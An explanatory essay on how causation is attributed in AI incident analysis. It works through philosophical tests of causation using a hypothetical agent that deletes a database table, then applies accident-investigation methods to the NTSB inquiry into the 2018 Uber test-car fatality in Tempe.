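# Causal attribution and causation in AI incident analysis: what a recorded causal link does and does not establish

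## What it means to say that something caused an incident

Causal attribution in AI incident analysis means recording what brought about a harm, or a failure that could have led to harm, involving an AI system. Accident investigators do this work, as do companies that write up their own outages, editors of public incident databases and, more recently, automated tools that read the stored records of AI agents (systems, usually built on a language model, that act through software by running commands, editing files or calling other programs). The result is often a single sentence, such as "the agent caused the data loss" or "the software contributed to the crash." Engineers rely on such sentences to decide what to repair, courts and insurers to decide who pays, and regulators to count how often a kind of failure happens.

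"Caused" can express several claims, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for another. In a hypothetical incident, an AI agent with access to a company's database runs a command at 10:00 that deletes a table of customer records. A maintenance script scheduled for 10:05 would have deleted the same table anyway, but nobody has noticed this. The company's write-up reads, "An AI agent caused the loss of the customer table." A reader could interpret that sentence in five ways.

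1. The agent was present or active in the events that led to the loss. This is involvement, and it leaves open whether the agent made any difference.
2. A traceable chain of influence ran from the agent to the loss, from the command through the database software to the missing rows.
3. The loss depended on the agent, so that without the agent the company would still have its table.
4. Out of all the factors behind the loss, the agent is the one worth naming.
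5. The agent, or someone behind it, is responsible for the loss.

Here the agent was certainly involved and the chain is easy to trace, but the claim of dependence is false because the company would have lost the table five minutes later even without the agent. Facts about the database cannot settle the other two claims. Choosing which of many factors to name (cause selection) depends partly on what the record is for, and judging responsibility also involves people's duties and what they knew.

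### Particular events and general tendencies

The write-up is about one loss on one morning. Philosophers call the cause of a particular event an actual cause, and they call the tendency of one kind of thing to produce another general causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the difference with smoking. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is about general causation, while the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years is about an actual cause.

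A general causal claim can be true while the matching particular claim is false, and vice versa. Wide agreement that agents with deletion rights endanger data would not show that an agent deleted a particular table, and one deleted table is weak evidence of any general tendency. Something that lowers the risk of a harm can even cause that harm in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) describes a patient who is very likely to have a heart attack. A surgeon operates and lowers the chance, but the operation itself triggers a heart attack. A safeguard on an AI system could likewise cause an incident of the kind it makes less likely.

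Investigators still use general knowledge to find actual causes. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) describes a method that uses knowledge of how kinds of events influence one another to determine whether one event caused another in a particular past scenario, given all the relevant facts. For example, an investigator who says that the script would have deleted the table is relying on knowledge of how schedulers behave.

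"Attribution" has two other meanings in neighbouring fields. In computer security it means working out who was responsible for an attack, and in machine learning it often means estimating which training examples influenced a model's output. Both are separate from the causal attribution of incidents and have their own methods.

### The but-for test

Lawyers have long tested for dependence by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The philosophical version goes back to a remark by David Hume in 1748, but later writers argue with David Lewis's theory from 1973. Lewis thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

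In symbols, write O(c) for "event c occurred", ¬ for "not", and □→ for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". For two distinct events c and e that both occurred, e depends on c when

¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e)

or, in words: if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred. On Lewis's account such a sentence is true when some possible world in which c and e are both missing is closer to the actual world than any in which c is missing and e still happens. For practical purposes the philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, suggests a simpler rule. Go to the moment of c, change the state of the world just enough to remove c, let things run forward under the actual laws, and see whether e turns up.

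The rule forbids what philosophers call backtracking, which is reasoning from the removed event back to its causes. This is an easy mistake to make with a system log. Suppose a full disk triggers an alert and then brings a service down. Someone might argue that without the alert, the disk could not have been full and the service would have stayed up, so the outage depended on the alert. But if the investigator holds the past fixed and removes only the alert, the disk is still full and the service still fails.

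The two events must also be distinct. An agent that runs a delete command also uses its permission to delete, but these may be one event described in two ways. If they are, the dependence of one on the other is not evidence of causation.

Language models add a complication because they usually choose words partly at random and may respond differently to the same input. In Lewis's version for such cases, e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. So an investigator might claim only that a clearer instruction would have made the deletion far less likely. But something can raise the chance of a harm without causing it. The waiting script raised the chance that the company would lose its table that morning, but it did not cause the loss because it deleted nothing.

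### The table that would have gone anyway

The deleted table breaks the but-for test. Let A be 1 if the agent runs its command and 0 if it does not, let S be 1 if the script deletes the table, and let D be 1 if the company loses the table. The script can delete the table only if the agent has not already done so. Two equations describe the whole arrangement:

S = 1 − A

D = max(A, S)

These are structural equations. Each one states how the value on the left responds to the values on the right. In the actual incident, A = 1, S = 0 and D = 1. To apply the test, we set A to 0 and work through the equations again. S becomes 1, because nothing has stopped the script, so D is still 1. The loss therefore did not depend on the agent, even though the agent's command deleted the table.

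This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more factors were each enough for the outcome, so removing one would not have changed it. The table is an example of pre-emption, the asymmetrical kind, in which one factor causes the outcome and prevents the other from causing it. In the symmetrical kind, neither factor pre-empts the other, as when two agents send the same delete command at the same instant. Lewis did not consider the symmetrical kind a fair test of a theory of causation, because people's judgements about it are unclear. Pre-emption is a harder problem for his theory, because almost everyone agrees on which factor was the cause.

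Lewis's solution was to define causation through chains of dependence. Even if e does not depend directly on c, c is a cause of e if a series of events links them, each depending on the one before. This handles some cases, such as one where a scheduler cancels the 10:05 job on receiving the agent's command, a second before the database carries the command out. Once the job is cancelled, the loss depends on the database carrying out the command, which in turn depends on the agent. The original story has no such chain, because the script stands ready until the table is gone. If the process had broken off at any point between the command and the loss, the script would still have caused the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this late pre-emption and describes pre-emption as the biggest problem for Lewis's theory.

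Lewis rejected, as a general policy, treating an event as a different event whenever its time or manner changes. The policy would make a data loss at 10:00 a different event from one at 10:05, so the 10:00 loss would depend on the agent, but it would also produce too many causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner changes the time and manner of the death, and would count as a cause of it. By the same reasoning, a slow network that delayed the agent's command by two seconds would be a cause of the data loss. Hall adds that a real cause need not affect the timing at all, since one can always imagine a backup built to produce exactly the same result at exactly the same moment.

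Still, the reply is useful in incident work, because the investigator chooses which outcome to explain, and that choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose the company's nightly backup was running late that day and would have copied the table at 10:03. Then the agent's deletion at 10:00 made the data unrecoverable, while the script's deletion at 10:05 would not have. The permanent loss of the customers' records therefore depended on the agent, even though the table's disappearance did not. A causal record that is vague about its outcome can be true on one reading and false on the other.

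### Holding the script at its actual value

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, proposed the best-known repair in 2001, and Halpern's version of 2015 is the simplest. A factor X = x is an actual cause of an outcome when it meets three conditions. The factor and the outcome both occurred. There is some set of other variables W, possibly empty, such that if W stays frozen at the values it actually had and X changes to some other value x′, the outcome does not occur:

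[X ← x′, W ← w] not-outcome

Finally, the factor must contain nothing superfluous. Without this condition, as Halpern points out, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

For the deleted table, let W be the script. The script deleted nothing, so we hold S at 0. If we then set A to 0, D becomes 0 and the table survives. The agent's command is therefore an actual cause of the loss. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) summarizes the idea by saying that A causes B if, conditional on some appropriate C, A is a but-for cause of B. Here C is the fact that the script did not delete the table.

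The same method does not count the script as a cause. Suppose we add a variable for whether the script was scheduled. If we set it to "not scheduled" and hold any other variables at their actual values, the table is still gone, because the agent deleted it. The standard example in the literature has the same structure. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's hits first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Under the 2001 definition, the analyst could suppose that Billy never threw. That made Suzy's throw a cause, but the definition needed an extra clause to keep the same reasoning from making Billy's throw a cause too. In 2015 Halpern dropped the clause and allowed variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. The analyst may therefore hold fixed that Billy's rock missed, but may not suppose that he never threw it.

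The 2015 definition has a drawback when two agents delete the table at the same instant. Freezing one command at its actual value leaves the table deleted whatever the other agent does, so neither command alone is a cause. The two together are a cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause, which he thinks is often what people mean by "cause" in ordinary talk.

Critics have focused on which variables an analyst may include and hold fixed. If the model omits the script and contains only the agent and the loss, the agent no longer counts as a cause, because there is no other variable to hold fixed. Halpern and Pearl accept that a verdict holds only relative to a model and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think the argument should be about which model better represents the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, add that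 people can agree on all the equations and still disagree about the cause. They also propose a stability test, under which a model is suspect if adding more variables would overturn its verdict, as adding the script does here.

In a harder case, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. The person who drinks it survives, and hardly anyone would say the antidote saved him. But one can write equations for this story that match those for two rocks hitting a bottle at the same time, where people do call each throw a cause. The AI counterpart would be crediting a safety filter for a week without incidents when no attack came. Some philosophers respond by holding variables at their normal values instead of their actual ones. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reply, in work summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody has a clear enough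 notion of "normal" for this, and that the matching equations leave out too much of one story or the other. One proposed rule is that a model should include enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation, but this looks circular if the aim is to define causation without presupposing it.

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. Hitchcock (2007) found none of the attempts to deal with pre-emption and overdetermination entirely satisfactory, and the question still seems to be open. For an investigator, the more pressing question is probably whether the model's equations are true. The equation S = 1 − A is a factual claim that the script, which never got to act, would have acted if the agent had not. If the script's credentials had expired the night before, the claim is false and the table's fate did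 depend on the agent. Somebody has to check the credentials to find out, because no definition of causation can settle it.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

In an older approach based on sufficiency, J. L. Mackie proposed in the 1960s that a cause is typically an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. The agent's command fits this definition. It was insufficient because the loss also required permission to delete and an unlocked table. It was non-redundant because those two conditions would not have caused the loss without it. The three together were sufficient for the loss, but they were not necessary because the table could also have been lost through the script.

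Richard Wright developed a related legal test called NESS, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In one of his cases, two fires advance on a house, and the first burns it down before the second arrives. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, a 2023 conference paper by Beckers, precisely states a direct form of the test. A set of facts is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values all the other variables take. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a sufficient set of actual facts that would not be sufficient without it. In the two-equation model, the agent's command passes on its own because D is 1 whenever A is 1, whatever the value of S, and nothing guarantees the loss once A is removed from the set. The script's place on the schedule fails because it does not guarantee D if S and A are both 0. With the two simultaneous agents, each command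 passes, which many people will find a more natural answer than "part of a cause".

The approach runs into trouble if "sufficient" means only that the outcome follows from the facts and the laws, because effects of a common cause then begin to look like causes of each other. Given how the system works, the alert about the full disk could have occurred only if the disk was full, and a full disk meant that the service had to fail. The alert therefore appears to belong to a sufficient condition for the outage. Hall avoids this by asking what would have followed if the alert alone had occurred at that moment. Beckers points out that the direct form of NESS cannot handle causes that work through intermediate steps, and prefers a version that adds a counterfactual condition. He also reports two types of example in which he thinks the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition gives the wrong answer.

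Many factors count as causes under the NESS test, including both the missing lock and the permission. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) use it in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* because it lets them identify something as *a* cause of an AI accident without having to say which cause was the most important. In their example, an imagined collision between an autonomous ship and a crewed one, the causes include several people's omissions and sensors degraded by salt.

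### Production and dependence

Hall argues that there are two concepts of causation, whereas the repairs above are attempts to make one concept fit every case. The first is dependence, which is the but-for relation. The second is production, in which one event helps bring about another through a connecting process. The two usually occur together, so people seldom notice the difference. The deleted table is a case of production without dependence, because a process ran from the agent's command to the loss, but the loss would have happened anyway.

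Dependence without production is less familiar. In Hall's example, Suzy is flying a bomber to its target while Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy fighter hundreds of miles away that would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing would not have taken place if Billy had not fired, but nothing passes from his fight to her aircraft. Hall calls this pattern double prevention because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. The pattern is easy to reproduce in software. It would arise in the table example if the agent deleted nothing but switched off a lock at 9:50, and at 10:05 the script deleted the table that the lock would have protected. The script would then have produced the loss, but the loss would also have depended on the agent. It would be false to say that the agent deleted the table, even though we would still have the table but for the agent.

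Hall argues for two concepts of causation because people hold five beliefs about it that cannot all be true of a single relation. Three concern connecting processes: that causes of causes are causes, that a continuous sequence of intermediate events links a cause to its effect, and that whether a process is causal depends only on its own character and the laws of nature. The other two are that dependence between distinct events is enough for causation, and that omissions can be causes. In double prevention, the belief about dependence conflicts with all three beliefs about processes, since no continuous sequence links Billy's shot to the bombing and their relation depends on what the enemy pilot would have done. Omissions lead to the same conflict. Hall concludes that the first three beliefs are true of production and the other two are true of dependence.

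Omissions bear most directly on incident records because so many of the causes people name there are absences, such as having no lock, no review or no rate limit. Suppose that, in the original story, a deletion lock would have stopped both the agent and the script.

| Factor | Process connecting it to the loss | Loss depended on it | Actual cause on Halpern's 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's command | Yes | No | Yes |
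| The script on the schedule | No | No | No |
| The missing deletion lock | No | Yes | Yes |

A log of the morning's events records the command but not the missing lock, because a lock that nobody installed produces no log entries. Someone who only traces the chain back from the damage will find the agent and stop there. If the company then removes the agent and changes nothing else, the script will delete the next table.

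Treating absences as causes risks counting too many of them. If a gardener fails to water some flowers and they die, their death depends on the gardener's omission, but it depends just as much on the Queen's failure to water them. Most people call only the gardener's omission a cause. Lewis held that both are causes and that the Queen's is not worth mentioning, while others include what is normal or expected in the definition of causation. On either view, "nobody had installed a lock" sounds like a cause largely because somebody could have been expected to install one.

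Tracing a causal chain can also mislead even when every link is sound. In Hall's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking allowed the hiker to carry on walking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to carry on. Likewise, an attack on a server may set off an alarm that leads an engineer to block the attacker, which keeps the service running. It would be wrong to record that the attack kept the service running. Some philosophers, including Lewis, insist that the attack did cause the service to keep running, and that this sounds wrong only because attacks generally do the opposite. Even they would agree that the service's survival did not depend on the attack.

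Production is much harder to define than dependence. Hall speculatively proposes comparing the real case with a simpler one in which the same process runs without any backup cause. Suppose an identical command destroys the table on a copy of the database where no script is scheduled. The loss there plainly depends on the command, so the matching process in the real case also counts as production. Hall leaves open how close the match has to be. Investigators do something similar when they replay a failure with one factor changed, though replaying an AI system raises problems of its own.

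Hall considers the objection that only production should be called causation, and he grants that production seems more central than dependence. People readily call Suzy's rock a cause, but when he asked about Billy's shot, the answers varied a lot. He keeps dependence as a second concept because explanations and decisions rely on it, and because he sees no other way to make sense of causation by omission. He also admits that he has no positive argument for sorting the five beliefs into exactly these two groups. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) surveys the main theories, including those based on processes and those based on counterfactuals, and finds that none gives a complete analysis, although some can complement one another. An investigator can reasonably ask both "what destroyed the table?" and "what would have saved it?" before philosophers agree, and in this incident the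 two questions have different answers.

### From cause to responsibility

None of these tests establishes who is responsible. Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses of "responsible", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. In their analysis, liability and moral responsibility generally require a causal link, although vicarious liability complicates this, and a causal link alone is never enough. Besides causation, Beckers requires that the agent had control over the action and believed that another action would have avoided responsibility. For example, a train driver whose train hits a car that crossed the line illegally has caused a death but is not responsible for it.

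The two papers disagree about whether an AI system itself can be responsible. Porter and colleagues hold that current systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, and that talk of shifting responsibility onto them may therefore help people and institutions avoid their own. Beckers wants a definition that applies to AI systems and that a system could use to choose its actions. He requires only a minimal form of control, which a system has over an action if the action results from the correct operation of its program. The agent had control by that standard when it deleted the table. Whether it is responsible then depends on what it believed about the alternatives, if it can be said to have beliefs.

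Porter and colleagues worry more that the person closest to the machine will be unfairly blamed. If an engineer had clicked "approve" on the agent's command, that click would be part of the causal chain, and people could easily conclude that the engineer alone should answer for the loss. Porter and colleagues call this scapegoating and cite concerns about it in the car industry, defence and healthcare. Some organisations have responded by avoiding causal language. NHS England's guidance on investigating patient safety incidents advises investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because of its association with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think this goes too far, because investigators who cannot talk about causes cannot explain how anybody came to be hurt.

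## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018: methods of accident investigation

Transport investigators still use the word "cause" but try to separate it from blame. One of their most detailed inquiries into an automated system concerns the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road when an Uber test car, a Volvo XC90, hit her. Experimental Uber software was doing all the driving, while an employee, the "vehicle operator", sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and published the results as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

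### The last six seconds

The software had been driving for about 19 minutes when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 350 feet ahead, and the car was traveling at 44 mph. The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". It then predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and started again. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary.

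| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | The operator is already looking down |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The car leaves a bend, about 243 feet away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane | |
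| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The software registers an emergency and withholds braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
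| 0.02 | | | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Herzberg was crossing the road throughout. Because the software discarded the record of her movement each time it relabelled her, it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. The NTSB gives two different explanations for why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In its narrative of the data, it attributes the failure to the lack of a crosswalk at that spot and a design that made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere. In its analysis, it treats recognising a pedestrian and expecting her to cross as separate abilities, and attributes the misclassification to the general difficulty of identifying objects. An allowance for jaywalkers would have fixed the classification if the first explanation is right, but would have improved only the predicted path if the second is.

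Uber had also restricted the braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then did nothing for one second, without alerting the operator when the delay began. Uber called this delay action suppression and had introduced it to avoid hard braking for false alarms. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the software applied it. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, but did not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

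The XC90 came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's cars switched it off whenever the Uber software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had put the phone in her bag and that, just before the crash, she was attending to the tablet operators used to log events. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

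### What the official finding includes and leaves out

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable cause of the accidents it investigates. In Tempe, the NTSB decided that this was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system". The reason it gave was that "she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed the contributing factors:

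- Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- Uber's "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency", meaning people's tendency to monitor a machine less well when it seldom fails
- "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk" (tests had found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood)
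- "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" by the Arizona Department of Transportation

It attributed all three of Uber's failings to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

This statement covers the reclassifications and the withheld braking only by implication, since a better risk assessment would presumably have dealt with them. The document's 19 numbered findings do cover the software. In these findings, Uber's poor response to the risk of complacency "contributed to the crash", whereas the limits on emergency braking and the disabling of Volvo's system "increased the risks" of testing on public roads. The second wording is a general claim about testing and leaves open whether either made a difference that night. One finding does mention the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path in this crash, but its subject is Uber's failure to manage the risk.

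The NTSB's rationale was that people should expect experimental software to fail, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. On that view, the software's errors are normal background conditions and the fault is the missing safeguards. But the same reasoning seems to apply to the operator, because the NTSB also concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Marc Green makes this complaint in *Death By Uber 4*, part of a series on his own website. He thinks the NTSB was right to focus on the inevitable loss of vigilance after 72 routine trips round the test route, but finds it inexplicable that it then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as a mere contributor.

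News reports of the finding placed the blame differently. Engadget's headline was *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), and TechSpot's was *NTSB blames human error in fatal Uber collision with pedestrian*. The trade magazine ISHN, in *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, treated the safety culture as the "major culprit", although the formal statement lists it as a contributing factor.

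### Drawing a why-because graph

Peter Ladkin and colleagues at Bielefeld University developed why-because analysis in the 1990s, mainly for aircraft accidents, and based it on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. The analyst starts from the outcome, draws an arrow to it from each factor it depended on, and then does the same for each of those factors. An arrow from A to B has to pass the but-for test. The factors with arrows into B must also be jointly sufficient for B, so if they could all be present without B happening, the analyst has missed a factor.

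A small graph of the Tempe crash, written as an indented list with each item's causes beneath it, might look like this.

- The car hit Herzberg
  - She was crossing in its path
  - The Uber software did not brake in time
    - It predicted no collision until 1.2 seconds before impact
      - It kept changing her class
      - It discarded her past positions at each change
    - It then withheld hard braking
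  - The operator did not brake or steer in time
    - She was looking down until about one second before impact
  - Volvo's emergency braking was off

The causal link from the operator's glance is well supported. The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car left the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped short of her. This figure is cautious because it subtracts the car's whole stopping time from the time to impact, which assumes the car keeps its cruising speed while braking. Stopping at 0.92 g takes about 70 of the 243 feet available, which leaves about 2.6 seconds to react.

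The sight-distance test behind this claim is weaker. Four days after the crash, a police officer stood in the road at night holding a bicycle while another drove the car towards her at 5 mph and reported seeing her from 637 feet away. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* calls the test "not very" fair and notes that the result varied by more than 170 feet depending on where the officer stood, probably because of the road's curve. Spotting a pedestrian is also easier for an officer who expects one. Still, the argument only requires a driver to notice Herzberg from 243 feet, and nothing blocked the view at that distance. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, which seems about right.

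Volvo simulated how its automatic brakes would have responded to 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the automatic brakes "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

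Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This result is evidence that the collision depended on the old software's failure to predict that she would cross. It is much weaker evidence for the causal arrow from the discarded positions, because the redesign that Uber described also allowed for jaywalking and phased out the one-second delay.

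The withheld braking may not belong in the graph. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but kept Uber's other limits, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds has the car hitting Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, which is longer than the time left. The delay therefore probably made the impact worse, but the collision did not depend on it. With instant braking at the limit of the tyres, the car might have stopped just in time. Whether the withheld braking counts as a cause of the collision thus depends on whether the analyst removes only the delay or the limits on braking as well.

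Most of the other causal links pass the but-for test because any one working safeguard could have prevented the crash. This differs from the case of the deleted table, where a backup cause would have produced the same result.

The sufficiency check is harder to pass. A pedestrian in the road and a failure to brake by both the software and the operator are not enough for a collision, since Volvo's system could still have stopped the car. Even with that system off, Herzberg might have jumped clear, so the graph must also include the fact that she did not. Once the analyst adds these facts, along with the speeds and positions, the collision follows from physics.

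The official finding fails this check. The NTSB listed an operator watching her phone, a company with a poor safety culture, a pedestrian away from a crosswalk and a lax state agency. These could all have been present that night without anybody being hurt if the software had predicted Herzberg's path and braked. The NTSB did not claim that its list was sufficient to produce the crash, but a database editor who copied only the probable cause and contributing factors would omit the software's failure to predict her path, on which the crash probably depended.

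Why-because analysis requires an investigator to state exactly what each arrow in the causal graph means, so a critic can challenge one arrow at a time. It gives no guidance on where to look for factors or how far back to go, and it works poorly for influences that only make an outcome more likely. For example, nobody can say with any confidence whether a second person in the car would have made the operator put her phone away.

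### Layers and levels

The NTSB often writes of "layers of safety redundancy", an idea similar to the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. In that model, an organisation's defences are slices of cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures by people close to the event, such as the operator's glance at her phone. Others are latent conditions that managers and designers created earlier.

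Uber had removed or weakened several slices before the crash. It had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and restricted its own, and in the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the footage. The model is useful for identifying decisions like these, which a log of the last six seconds would not show. It is less useful for showing how the slices affect one another. For example, Uber's software delayed braking partly to give the operator time to take over, so its design depended on the operator being attentive.

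An AcciMap shows more of these connections. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed this type of diagram in 1997. It has six levels, from government down to physical equipment, with arrows for influences within and between them. The factors the NTSB documented fit on it roughly as follows.

| Level | Factors in the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Government policy | An Arizona executive order allowed testing without requiring companies to apply |
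| Regulators and associations | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked only for voluntary safety reports |
| Company management and local government | Uber had no safety division and cut each crew to one operator |
| Technical and operational management | Engineers disabled Volvo's brakes; supervisors rarely reviewed the video |
| Events and people's actions | Herzberg crossed; the software reclassified her; the operator watched her phone |
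| Equipment and surroundings | A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath; the bicycle had no side reflectors |

The method can add factors such as the brick pattern, which is not listed in the probable cause or the contributing factors. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash, which suggests that officials thought the pattern might tempt people to cross. But an analyst would need evidence about Herzberg's route to draw an arrow from the bricks to her decision to cross, and the investigators could not establish how she had reached the median.

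Arrows on an AcciMap can mean anything from "made possible" to "encouraged", and readers may take them as stronger causal claims. Stanton and Salmon's *Actor Map and AcciMap* presents a full map of this crash and describes the wider influences on it as "necessary for the collision to occur". That is a but-for claim, and the evidence for it is thin at the top of the diagram. A stricter application process in Arizona might have prevented the crash by forcing Uber to monitor its operators, but the NTSB observed that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules on automated vehicles work.

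Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, used this crash to compare eight methods and recommended AcciMap for road collisions in the UK. Only AcciMap and Leveson's method, described below, covered all six of Rasmussen's levels, and AcciMap also satisfied six of his seven principles of accident causation, more than any other method. The comparison was not entirely neutral, because Rasmussen had devised both AcciMap and these criteria, as the researchers more or less concede. They also scored the methods' practicality from their own experience of applying all eight.

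### Treating the crash as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to describing accidents as chains of failures. Her systems-theoretic accident model and processes (STAMP), published in 2004, treats safety as a control problem. Regulators control companies, managers control engineers and operators, and operators and software control machines. Each controller acts on a model of what it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. An accident happens when the system as a whole fails to enforce a safety constraint, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

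The model's method for analyzing accidents is causal analysis based on systems theory (CAST). An analyst first names the hazard and the constraint, which in Tempe would be that the car must not come dangerously close to people. The analyst then draws the control structure that should have enforced that constraint and asks, for each controller, what it was supposed to do, what it did, what information it had and why its action made sense at the time. Next, the analyst looks for flaws that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication or a gradual loosening of standards, and finally makes recommendations.

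The method suits the Tempe crash because almost nothing broke. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect in the car. The software controlled the brakes using a model that represented Herzberg as a series of new objects, most of them in other lanes or standing still. When the model became accurate enough to show a collision, the software, by design, left the response to the operator but did not alert her until a second later, when there was no time to act.

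Management had an inaccurate model too. The software's emergency design relied on an alert human as backup. Between April 2017 and February 2018, however, Uber's video checks caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The company therefore had feedback that its backup was unreliable, yet during those months it took the second person out of the car. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had done this because everything was going so well, and called the decision automation complacency on the company's part.

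CAST shows these mismatches between controllers better than a why-because graph does, but it does not establish dependence. After almost any accident, an analyst can find some control that was inadequate, and can write "inadequate feedback" beside an arrow without showing that better feedback would have changed the outcome. CAST also needs evidence of what people believed, which is often hard to get. The claim that the operator had become complacent rests on general research and on her 73 automated trips round the route. This is plausible, but it infers what one person did from what people generally do, and she gave investigators a different account of where her attention was. Green dismisses "automation complacency" as folk psychology that places the fault in the operator's mind.

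### Where to stop

Each of these methods can keep tracing earlier causes indefinitely. The operator looked down because she was watching a show, and she could do so unnoticed because supervisors rarely checked the cameras. The supervisors were lax because the safety culture was weak. Arizona had no process for detecting that weakness, partly because NHTSA had not provided one. An analyst who labels any of these causes the root cause is making a choice that the facts alone do not determine.

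Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that analysts tend to stop when they reach something familiar, run out of information, or find a politically acceptable answer. Sidney Dekker, a writer on human error, says in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) that a root cause is the place where somebody stopped looking. Richard Cook, a physician who studied failures in medicine, goes further in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), arguing that accidents in well-defended systems need several faults, each insufficient alone, so it is a mistake to name one of them as the root cause.

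People who use root-cause analysis can accept nearly all of this and reply that prevention has to start somewhere, so investigators can sensibly stop at the deepest factor that somebody has the power to correct. Tracing the Tempe crash back to the invention of the car would help no one. This is a good reason for choosing what to fix, but it does not show that the chosen factor mattered more than the others. An organisation with different powers could properly stop at a different factor.

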